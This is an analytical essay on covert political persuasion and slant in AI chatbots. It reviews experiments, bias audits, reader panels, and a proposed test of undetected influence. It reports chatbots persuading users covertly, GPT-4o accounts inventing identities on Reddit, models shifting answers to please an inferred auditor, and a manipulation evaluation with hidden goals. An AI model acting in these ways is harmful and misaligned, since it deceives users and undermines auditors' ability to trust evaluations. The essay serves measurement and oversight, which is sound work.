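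Velez and colleagues argue that a company would find it hard to persuade people both effectively and secretly. Chances to bring up politics are rare, and a brief remark in a conversation about something else does little. To persuade more, the company would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, which users would be more likely to notice. Users who notice may leave. They may also be harder to persuade, as people were when DiGiuseppe and Robison told them that ChatGPT was biased against their party.

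The experiment supports parts of this. People in the covert group were 0.113 SD less willing to recommend the platform and 0.113 SD less willing to keep using it. The researchers also took 437 messages that the covert chatbot had answered by mentioning UBI, and generated a second reply to each using the more forceful instruction from the open conversation. A model trained to predict which answers people prefer chose the covert reply in 67% of pairs, and in 80% of those where the forceful reply also mentioned UBI.

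Others see the same bottleneck outside experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used a chatbot to text voters, only 1.7% of whom replied. But a campaign has to interrupt people, whereas an everyday assistant already has their attention. Tadepalli also explicitly leaves aside what an AI in control of a platform could do. The article notes that Republicans bought most of the AI-generated advertising and then did about four points worse in key races than the polls had predicted. A polling error of that size could easily hide a one-point effect like the one Velez and colleagues estimate.

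The evidence that users would leave is too weak to support the argument. People said they were less willing to continue, but they trusted the platform as much as the other groups did and sent about as many messages. That isn't strong evidence of loyalty either, because they were paid to have ten conversations a week. Nobody in the experiment had to choose between this chatbot and a rival without being paid to use it, so the cost to a company could be larger or smaller than the survey answers suggest.

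It also isn't clear what put people off. They may have objected to manipulation, or just to an assistant that kept bringing up UBI and disagreeing with them. If disagreement was the problem, slant that users agree with would do a company little harm. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. Those who heard the case for it rated the chatbot as more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more afterwards, than those who heard the case against it. So misleading people doesn't always annoy them. But both chatbots were trying to persuade people, so the study can't show whether either was more popular than one that wasn't.

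A more serious difficulty is that a company can wait for users to bring up politics and then slant the answer, as in the social media test. Velez and colleagues reply that users rarely ask, citing Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). In late September, about 5.75% of US conversations on Anthropic's Claude app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for.

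Those shares rise sharply around an election. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US conversations on Election Day touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. Averages over eight weeks of ordinary use don't show this concentration. Users were much more likely to want help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races or ballot measures. Voters know little about these contests, so they have little to compare a slanted answer with. And if the effects of covert persuasion fade within days, those of an answer read on Election Day have hardly any time to fade before the vote.

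A model can also have many opportunities to slant its output when users rarely ask for recommendations. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that only 3% of political conversations in April and May 2026 ended in advice, while nearly half produced an explanation and more than a fifth an analysis or summary. A model can stress one side and leave out the other in any of these formats, and Shu and colleagues' historical summaries moved opinions without recommending anything.

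Hidden AI persuasion has also worked in a real community. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts changed more minds than about 98% of real users, partly by inventing identities such as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The forum suited them unusually well, since its members ask for arguments. Linch still thinks that AI has much less influence in the real world than laboratory results suggest. The researchers dropped the study after a backlash, which fits the claim that discovery hurts the persuader, but the accounts had already persuaded people by then.

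Covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors, and not only users, could look for it by asking the same questions repeatedly and watching for answers that become more political. This would have worked well on the study's own chatbot, because "universal basic income" is an easy phrase to search for. An assistant that left out one side's best argument would be harder to catch, since an auditor would first have to know what a balanced answer contains.

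## Scoring slant with 10,007 readers and with AI judges

Auditors like those Velez and colleagues propose can set a standard of balance in two main ways, both of which depend on somebody's idea of the middle. Some researchers ask thousands of readers and average their opinions. AI companies mostly write rules for a fair answer and have a model apply them.

### Eighteen judgements from each reader

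In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models from eight companies about 30 contested American topics, such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 Americans compared the answers in pairs, without seeing which models had written them, and made 180,126 evaluations, or 18 per person.

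In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall explains that readers said whether an answer was slanted and in which direction, and that a model's score is the average of those judgments. For example, "slanted left" could be coded as −1, "not slanted" as 0 and "slanted right" as +1, though the study's own coding may differ. If 50 of 100 readers say left, 35 say neither and 15 say right, the score is −0.35. But the score would also be −0.35 if 35 readers said left and 65 said neither, so the average doesn't show how much readers disagreed about the direction.

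If the evaluations are spread evenly, each model has about 250 on each topic. With the first set of replies above, the margin of error would be about 0.09, or 0.16 for a party that makes up a third of the readers. Scores for a whole company are therefore more reliable than, say, Democrats' scores for one model on school vouchers.

### What Democrats and Republicans saw

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger slant and saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw one in the models of seven. One widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics.

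Readers thought OpenAI's models leaned furthest left, about four times as far as Google's. They rated models from Elon Musk's company xAI as the second most left-leaning, although Musk often complains about "woke" AI. Average ratings for Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

Answers about the death penalty show what readers were reacting to. A model from Alibaba wrote that abolition "promotes fairness" and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and readers rated its answer as left-leaning. They rated an answer from Google's Gemini as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as leaning fairly far right.

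An average across topics can hide differences like these. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* compared 31 models with legislators, judges and voters, and found that a small overall lean often came from extreme views on different topics that cancelled out. Someone who asks about only one of those topics gets the extreme view.

### Why agreement between the parties matters

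Many Democrats agreed with Republicans that the answers leaned left, which is the strongest evidence that the slant is partly in the text. If slant were only in the reader, Democrats would have called a typical answer right-leaning while Republicans called it left-leaning, much as each camp thought the Beirut coverage favored the other.

The reference-point model shows how strong this evidence is. The table lists the average score each camp would give if left-leaning readers put the middle at −1, right-leaning readers put it at +1, and both have a criterion of 1.5.

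| Text | Left-leaning readers | Right-leaning readers | Half of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s = −2 | −0.30 | −0.93 | −0.62 |
| s = −1 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.35 |
| s = 0 | +0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| s = +1 | +0.69 | 0 | +0.35 |

Only the text at −2 gets a negative score from both camps. So if Democrats on average say an answer leans left, it must be to the left of what *they* treat as neutral. Comparisons between models are safer than any single score because every column in the table puts the texts in the same order, but each has its zero in a different place.

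Two other explanations could weaken this conclusion. First, members of both parties may have heard that AI leans left and answered accordingly. Hiding the models' names doesn't rule this out, but that expectation can't explain why readers rated Gemini so much closer to neutral than OpenAI's models. Second, Democrats may have recognised and reported the Democratic position in an answer while still thinking the answer was fair. The answer would then not have to be to the left of what they consider the middle. But the slant would still be visible in the text, since people from both parties identified it.

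These scores measure slant relative to the views of the American public in 2025, or more exactly of the people who joined the panel. If all those readers overlooked the same option, such as one that neither American party supports, an answer that left it out would score as neutral. Because the scores divide readers only by party, they can't separate a reader's own opinion from the norms of the group.

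### A prompt for neutrality

The researchers also instructed the models to take a neutral stance. Readers then saw less slant, with the largest drop among Republicans, who also became slightly more interested in using the models. Harrison reports that people trusted the neutral answers more, and that these answers more often contained words such as "complex", "careful" and "sides".

This doesn't show that the answers had less influence, because the scores record only how they seemed. A neutrality prompt might add cautious phrases to an answer that still gives most of its evidence to one side, much as the single answer for the opponent in Epstein and colleagues' voice-assistant experiment hid the slant without weakening it. To test whether the answers had less influence, researchers would have to measure readers' opinions as well as their ratings.

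Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave the highest quality ratings to answers that scored as unslanted. Hall takes this as a sign that people don't want an AI that echoes their politics. That may be right, but it depends on how the answers were sorted. If each reader's own rating decided which answers counted as unslanted, those answers would include some that favored the reader's side without the reader noticing.

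### Accurate answers that look slanted

Westwood and colleagues warn that perceived slant should be only one of several criteria for judging a model. They don't think readers were mistaking facts for bias, because most of their questions were about values, which facts alone can't settle. Readers could easily make that mistake on other subjects. Hall told Harrison that people may find a wrong answer neutral or a correct one slanted. He suspects that even a just-the-facts tone might strike people as biased.

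A company that tried only to lower its perceived slant could therefore end up with false balance. In February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society, and it answered that this was for each person to decide. The answer was bad even though it favoured neither side. Hall wants developers to test separately whether a model can distinguish questions of evidence from questions of values.

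### Scores for newer models

Companies have since replaced the models in these tests, and the ranking changed even within 2025. When the researchers repeated the survey in late summer, Grok had overtaken OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning. Hall told Harrison that surveys of this size cost too much to run regularly, so newer scores mostly come from other methods.

In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races, telling them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time and GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time (Bot Mutiny, *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds*, 2026). GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, so it wasn't just following local opinion.

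Readers in a survey rated Grok the most left-leaning model, and about a year later it picked Republicans almost every time when forced to choose. Its developer may have changed it a great deal, but the two tests also measure different things. A model can explain a policy in terms that readers find left-wing and still pick Republicans in a forced choice. OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the developer interface, which doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

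Quiz scores are no steadier. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a 2026 forum post, notes that GPT-5.6 was then the furthest left of all models on one quiz, while the older GPT-4o was among the most moderate. The post also asks whether a model that scored exactly in the middle would be neutral or biased towards centrism.

Experts can replace ordinary readers as judges. In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* (2026), experts judged 12,542 answers from four chatbots and found a material flaw in 90% of the answers about the midterms. That figure covers more than slant, because a factual error or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet also counted as a flaw. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. The experts judge slant against their own idea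 of the middle, so they would miss a lean they all share.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an automated test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. On immigration, for example, one version includes the phrase "racist border militarization" and another includes "our country is being invaded".

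OpenAI's standard for a fair answer is its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. The company wrote reference answers to illustrate the standard and then defined five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another where several legitimate views exist
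- refusing to answer without a good reason

A model called GPT-5 thinking scored each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. It was also one of the models being tested, so it scored its own answers too.

The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias was worst on emotionally charged questions, and charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. The reference answers, the nearest thing in the test to balanced text, also scored above zero. Their score works like a false-alarm rate, so the important measure is how far a model exceeds it.

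OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure understates how often political responses are biased. If politics came up as often as in Anthropic's September figures for Claude (about 5.75% of US conversations), 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.17% of the political ones. That is still far below Forum AI's 90%, mainly because the two organisations asked very different questions and counted different faults.

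People at OpenAI set the reference point by writing the rules and the reference answers. They decided which views are legitimate and what counts as a neutral question. For one topic, the neutral version is "Are young moms happy?" If the writers and the grader all leave a viewpoint out of the legitimate range, an answer that omits it will get a perfect mark for coverage.

### Anthropic's paired requests

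*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that Anthropic uses to measure bias without having to define the political center. The test consists of 1,350 pairs of requests, each asking for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as a persuasive essay for the Democrats' healthcare policy and another for the Republicans'. A model is even-handed if it answers both requests with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It would fail if it wrote three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

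Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading. The second column shows how often a model's answers acknowledged the opposing view.

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing views |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% |

Grok 4 ranked among the most even-handed models in the same year that readers scored Grok as the most left-leaning. These results are compatible because a model can write equally good essays for either side on request and still lean left when someone asks it an open question.

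A sycophantic model could also score well on even-handedness by arguing equally hard for whichever side the user is on. Each user would see only the half of the pair that agreed with them. The measure of opposing views partly guards against this, but even the best model acknowledged the other side in fewer than half its answers.

Symmetry is also the wrong standard when the evidence is much stronger for one side, because a model that presents both sides as equally well supported has to exaggerate the evidence for one of them. The test also depends on someone's choice of pairs. It covers disputes between American liberals and conservatives, so a slant that both camps share would appear in both halves of every pair and would not affect the score.

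Anthropic still reports this kind of test in its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, which has a section on political bias and even-handedness and another on election integrity.

### When AI judges agree with each other

Anthropic checked its grader by having other models grade some of the same answers. Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. In a similar exercise, people agreed 85% of the time. Anthropic concludes that models are more consistent judges.

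Much of the 92% agreement could arise by chance. The six models passed about 90% of the time on average, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on about 82% of them. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one reply was polite but avoided the request, or one side's argument was clearly more persuasive. The two graders thus applied somewhat different standards of fairness, even with the same instructions.

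Two models trained on much the same text may agree because they share a view of what counts as neutral, so consistent scores aren't necessarily accurate. Hall argues that companies shouldn't grade themselves, partly because the public won't trust the result and partly because models' judgements often differ from Americans' own. The survey supports the second reason, since models were poor at predicting whether people would find another model's answer biased.

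*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, although a left-leaning model might be expected to overlook left-wing slant. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left articles and only 2.0% of far-right ones, but both percentages are so low that the models may have avoided extreme labels. In the reference-point model, a judge that sees neutral articles as left-leaning has a middle to the right of whoever originally labelled them. A company therefore can't use a questionnaire about a model's opinions to predict how it will judge slant, and would have to test it directly on texts whose slant is known.

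### Models that adapt to the auditor

A model's answers can also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models standard political questionnaires and varied only a sentence about the person asking. Without that sentence, all six leaned left. On the 500 survey questions that most divide Americans, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70% to 77% of the time.

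When the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share dropped to between 14% and 43%. When the questioner claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to between 85% and 93%. Introducing the questioner as an academic auditor changed almost nothing.

Törnberg and Schimmel think this is because the models already treat the questioner as a researcher who wants a liberal answer. When asked to describe the likely questioner, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, they chose the one Democrats prefer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for the declared progressive.

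These replies are suggestive, but a model's account of why it gave an answer may be wrong. A left-leaning model might also treat its own answer as the one people want. More simply, the big shift may have happened because "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" works as an instruction to answer like a conservative. The researchers reply that the models furthest to the left at the start moved furthest to the right (a correlation of 0.80), whereas models truly committed to left-leaning views should have resisted the shift. But a model that starts further left has more room to move right, whatever causes the shift, and with only six models that correlation isn't quite statistically significant.

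Whichever explanation is right, a score from an anonymous questionnaire shows only how a model answers anonymous questionnaires. Törnberg and Schimmel don't claim that the left lean is an illusion, and they say nobody knows what a neutral prompt would be. They compare models against the recorded opinions of Democrats and Republicans from 2017 to 2021, which places a model between the two parties but can't reveal a slant common to both. They recommend that auditors vary who appears to be asking and report the full range of answers.

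Some prompts in OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests reveal the user's politics by asking a charged question or requesting a partisan essay. Westwood and colleagues used plain questions that don't reveal the user's politics, so their readers scored answers written without that information. Most people who use a chatbot every day have already given it information about themselves.

### What ChatGPT told 160 of its own users

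ChatGPT's memory uses earlier conversations to tailor later answers. In the last four days before the 2026 midterms, Princeton researchers tested whether this affects what ChatGPT says about politics. For the study, reported in the Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that asked questions through their own accounts. The questions covered candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and whom to vote for.

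The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. The repeats were needed because ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary. If two answers without memory differ by 0.5 points on a slant scale by chance, and an answer with memory differs from one without by 0.6, only the extra 0.1 can be due to memory.

Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without knowing whether memory had been on. Memory increased the difference between answers by 0.12 SD, or about 0.1 points on the scale. It also moved answers 0.10 SD towards the user's party.

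The researchers call their analysis preliminary, and the effects are small, far smaller than the swings Törnberg and Schimmel found. Real users seldom begin a question by declaring their party, and an open question leaves more room for a mixed answer than a multiple-choice one. Still, the effects run in the direction users are least likely to notice. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the researchers think the slant comes from what the answers emphasise.

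*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes an early summary in which answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. The later version reports no substantial differences in sources or tone, so those early findings may not hold.

Where the judges place the political center matters less here than in most tests. If both set zero half a point too far to the left, every rating would be off by about the same amount, and the difference between memory on and memory off would stay the same. It would be more serious if neither judge noticed when an answer leaves out a candidate's weak point. If memory also made such omissions more common, the true effect would be larger than 0.10 SD. Human raters from both parties could check a sample of answers for these omissions.

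### Partisan sites that look like local news

Most of these tests examine the wording of an answer, and OpenAI explicitly excludes web search from its own. But a neutrally worded answer can pass on one side's material. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested seven chatbots in September 2026 with questions about candidates and issues that 12 partisan websites had covered. The websites pose as independent local newspapers; six lean left and six lean right.

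Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes results from a Politico magazine article by two NewsGuard analysts. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan. ChatGPT cited them most often (70.8%) and Grok least (29.2%). That gap is probably real, but each chatbot answered only 24 questions, so the smaller differences between the other five may be chance.

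The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts say this may be because the left-leaning sites publish far more. If so, the slant comes from the supply of articles, and instructing the chatbots to write neutrally wouldn't remove it. The combined 48.2% doesn't apply to election questions in general, because NewsGuard chose subjects it knew the sites had covered.

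NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result. It sells reliability labels for sources, as Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out, and it is launching a chatbot limited to sources it rates as reliable, according to Pew Research Center. This makes independent evidence more valuable, but it isn't a reason to disbelieve the figures.

A month later, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), a report by the broadcaster NPR, found that ChatGPT drew on another network of such sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those NPR tested, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). When NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first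 and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site whose 16 articles are all about him.

A reader could hardly notice this from the text. The claim that McCann has the most detailed published plan might be true, and the link leads to what looks like a local paper. An AI judge that sees only the answer would have the same difficulty.

NewsGuard relies on its own judgement of which outlets are partisan and which hide their partisanship. If all its analysts regarded an outlet as mainstream, they wouldn't count a chatbot's heavy use of it as slant. They also can't count sites that nobody has identified yet, and NPR couldn't find out who runs the sites it discovered.

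## How to test for influence that people do not notice

Reader panels and AI judges can show how slanted an answer looks, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. Large persuasion trials measure how far opinions move and usually don't check whether people noticed they were being influenced.

### What the largest trials measure

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the studies of opinion, people rated a policy on three 0-to-100 scales, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. In the first two studies, talking to AI moved people's ratings about 14 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did.

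People also rated their partner on qualities such as the strength of the arguments and how much they had learned. The main results include no measure of whether they thought the partner was one-sided or trying to persuade them. The closest question was whether the partner had "lied or made things up", and the answers barely correlated with how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). The researchers chose not to ask whether the partner was an AI, because most people took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. A question about persuasion could have had the same effect.

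AI developers' own tests have a similar gap. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. The model always had a hidden goal, and in one condition it also had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. The two main measures were how often the model used such tactics and how much people changed their beliefs and behaviour, including whether they would commit money. Neither measured whether people noticed the influence. The number of tactics didn't consistently predict the amount of influence, so developers still need to test human participants rather than only count tactics in transcripts.

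Adding a question about bias to this experiment wouldn't be enough, because the control group read information cards that also favoured one side. Nobody saw balanced information, so the experiment couldn't show how often people report bias when there is none.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges reported bias in 48.6% of debates that nobody had manipulated, and in 49.3% to 61.1% of debates that the researchers had manipulated, depending on the method. That gives a d′ between about 0.02 and 0.32, where 0 means judges could not tell the two kinds of debate apart. When the manipulation was a fallacy, 53.9% of judges reported bias, but only 23.7% of all judges named the right side. If everyone who reported bias had picked one of the two sides at random, about 27% of all judges would have been right. These figures are rough because each condition had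 only 70 to 80 judges. Still, without the unmanipulated debates, it would have looked as if more than half the judges had detected the fallacies.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if they distort people's decisions in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

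The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions. An authority has to show all four and a plausible causal link between them. The right-hand column lists what an experiment could contribute.

| Condition | What an experiment could add |
| --- | --- |
| A company or other organisation has marketed the system, put it into service or used it | Nothing |
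| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Whether people report the slant, and whether they can see it when they compare versions |
| The techniques aim to distort behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | How far the system moves the average member of each audience |
| The result is significant harm, or harm is reasonably likely | Little, because researchers can't ethically cause significant harm |

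The Commission considers a technique subliminal if it can influence people while they are unaware of the influence, how it works or its effects. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) recommended a similar definition, under which being unaware of any one of the three is enough. Most of the Commission's examples are things like briefly flashed images and very quiet sounds. The example closest to a slanted answer is misdirection, in which a system draws attention to some content so that people don't notice other content.

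*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that it would be hard to prove that a text chatbot uses subliminal techniques, since users are conscious of the conversation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites an analysis of many studies in which subliminal stimuli had a minimal and statistically insignificant effect. But subliminal stimuli, such as flashed images, are a poor comparison for slanted text, because a reader can be fully conscious of every sentence in an answer and still not know what it leaves out.

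The ban also covers techniques that people are aware of but can't resist, so a system can be illegal even if people notice its influence. An influence that people don't notice may still be legal, because the Commission requires a substantial effect on people's decisions and excludes lawful persuasion. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 SD, which would probably be too small an effect, and a shift in opinion isn't yet a harmful decision.

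Two points in the guidelines still favour testing. Authorities should normally consider the "average" individual within the group that a system targets, which is a reason to report results for each audience separately. They also don't have to wait for the effects to occur if there is enough evidence, including scientific evidence, that they are likely. The guidelines aren't binding, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that about a year after the ban took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement. So nobody yet knows what evidence a court would accept.

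### A test of both influence and notice

The following test is a synthesis. Its parts come from earlier experiments and standard statistics, but nobody appears to have run them together.

1. Write several versions of an answer to a contested question, each with a known amount of slant. For example, each version could contain twelve accurate arguments of similar strength, as judged beforehand by people from both sides. The balanced version has six arguments for a policy and six against. The others run from 7:5 to 10:2 in favour, and from 5:7 to 2:10 against, which makes nine versions in all. Questions about values suit this method best, because an even split isn't balanced when the evidence clearly favours one side.

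2. Recruit people from two communities that disagree about the policy, including people who disagree with their own community. Ask for their own opinion and, separately, what they think most people around them would consider a fair answer. Without the dissenters, the test can't separate the effect of opinion from the effect of the community.

3. Measure everyone's attitudes several weeks beforehand, among questions on other subjects. Then randomly assign each person one version to read, and measure attitudes again straight afterwards and a few weeks later. The later measurement matters because effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

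4. Ask about notice only after the first set of attitude questions. Begin with an open question, such as what the person thought of the answer and what it seemed to be for. Then ask which side it favoured, if either, and by how much.

5. Show each person two answers on a new topic, one balanced and one slanted, and ask which is more favourable to a named side. The topic has to be new because people would otherwise recognise the version they had already read.

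6. For each audience, plot the attitude shift and the share who noticed against the amount of slant.

Live conversations would be more realistic than fixed answers, but they make the amount of slant harder to control, because a chatbot's arguments depend partly on what the user says. Researchers could run the test with fixed answers first and then repeat it with chatbots instructed to slant their answers by different amounts. When analysing the second test, they should group participants by the instruction their chatbot received rather than by the slant in the transcript, which users partly influence.

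### Separating sensitivity from the reference point

The choice between two answers in step 5 measures sensitivity. Nobody can say "neither", so it makes little difference how readily a person calls things slanted. If p is the proportion of correct choices,

d′ = √2 × z(p).

Guessing gives 50% correct and a d′ of 0, while 76% correct gives a d′ of about 1.

Asking readers which answer is more favourable to a policy works better than asking which is more slanted, because people with different ideas of the middle can still agree on the order. In the reference-point model, a supporter of the policy whose middle is at +1 would say the balanced answer was more slanted than one at +1, and would seem to have got it wrong. The question about favourability also has a right answer, as does asking shoppers to name the promoted book.

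Researchers can get the rest from the questions in step 4. Which way an audience thinks the balanced version leans shows where that audience's middle is. How often the audience calls any version slanted, in either direction, then gives an idea of its criterion. Researchers would still have to assume that people apply the same criterion in both directions, or ask them to explain their ratings.

Comparing two answers side by side is much easier than judging a single answer in ordinary use, so step 5 shows the most that people can notice. If an audience does well in step 5 but seldom reports slant in step 4, they can notice the slant but either don't look for it or don't object to it.

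### The highest slant that goes unnoticed

For each audience, the test would find the highest level of slant that readers report no more often than they mistakenly report slant in balanced answers (the false-alarm rate). The main result would be how much attitudes shift at that level, which is the most influence an answer could have without drawing more complaints than a balanced one.

A small study could easily overestimate how strong a slant can be without people noticing it. With 50 people per version, even a large rise in complaints might not be statistically significant, and the researchers would conclude that a strong slant had gone unnoticed. They should set a margin in advance, for example five percentage points, and count a version as unnoticed only if the data rule out a larger rise.

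Under the reference-point model, a reader whose middle is at +1 is as far from a text at +2 as from a balanced text at 0, so the slanted text draws no more complaints. For a reader whose middle is at −1, any positive slant draws more complaints than a balanced text. A company could therefore slant its answers heavily towards one audience's views without that audience noticing, but could hardly slant them in that direction at all without the other audience noticing.

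This example uses invented numbers. It shows only the balanced answer and the four answers that favour the policy. In each audience, 2,800 people read each version. Shifts are towards the policy, compared with the balanced answer.

| Arguments for and against | Supporters who notice | Supporters' shift | Opponents who notice | Opponents' shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6:6 | 24% | | 22% | |
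| 7:5 | 18% | 0.02 SD | 24% | 0.03 SD |
| 8:4 | 16% | 0.05 SD | 36% | 0.07 SD |
| 9:3 | 23% | 0.08 SD | 54% | 0.11 SD |
| 10:2 | 38% | 0.10 SD | 70% | 0.13 SD |

Supporters complain about the 9:3 answer no more than about the balanced one, so their largest unnoticed shift is 0.08 SD. For opponents, the 7:5 answer is the most slanted within the five-point margin, with a shift of 0.03 SD. Opponents move further than supporters at every level, but much more of the supporters' movement goes unnoticed.

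Averaging the two audiences would hide a 14-point rise in complaints from opponents, because supporters complain less than before. Overall, 26% of people notice the slant in the 8:4 answer and 23% call the balanced one slanted, a difference within the margin.

Suppose also that 80% of supporters and 81% of opponents correctly pick the answer more favourable to the policy when choosing between a 9:3 and a 6:6 answer. Both audiences then have a d′ of about 1.2. If d′ were calculated from their reports of slant instead, it would be about 0 for supporters and 0.9 for opponents. The supporters can therefore see the slant when they compare answers, so a course in spotting bias might do little for them, and showing them what a balanced answer contains might help more.

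### Why comparing people who noticed with people who didn't is misleading

Researchers cannot reliably tell whether noticing protects people by comparing how much a slanted answer moved readers who noticed the slant and readers who didn't. Slant affects who notices, so the people who notice a slanted answer aren't comparable with those who don't, or with those who object to a balanced answer. Researchers have made this comparison for partisan chatbots, search rankings and shopping assistants, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports a version of it, in which judges who detected the bias were no more accurate than the rest.

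In another invented example, slant raises every reader's support for a policy by 5 points on a 100-point scale, whether or not the reader notices it.

| Reader | Share of readers | Support after a balanced answer | Support after a slanted answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls every answer slanted | 20% | 30 | 35 |
| Reports slant only when it is there | 20% | 50 | 55 |
| Never reports slant | 60% | 60 | 65 |

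Among people who read the slanted answer, those who noticed the slant average 45 and the rest average 65. Noticing seems to have reduced the slant's influence by 20 points.

A more careful researcher might compare people who reported slant in the slanted answer with people who reported it in the balanced answer, and do the same for people who reported none. Only the first kind of reader reports slant in the balanced answer, with an average of 30, so people who noticed the slant seem to have moved by 15 points. People who reported no slant average 57.5 after the balanced answer and 65 after the slanted one, so they seem to have moved by 7.5 points. Noticing therefore appears to have made people twice as easy to persuade. This conclusion is wrong, as is the earlier one drawn from the same data.

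Using each person's change in attitude instead of their final score would fix the problem in this example, because everyone moves by 5 points. It wouldn't help if people who notice slant are also easier or harder to persuade, for instance because they read more carefully, or if being persuaded makes an answer seem fairer.

The main result of the test above avoids the problem because both curves are averages over everyone who was randomly assigned a version, whether or not they noticed.

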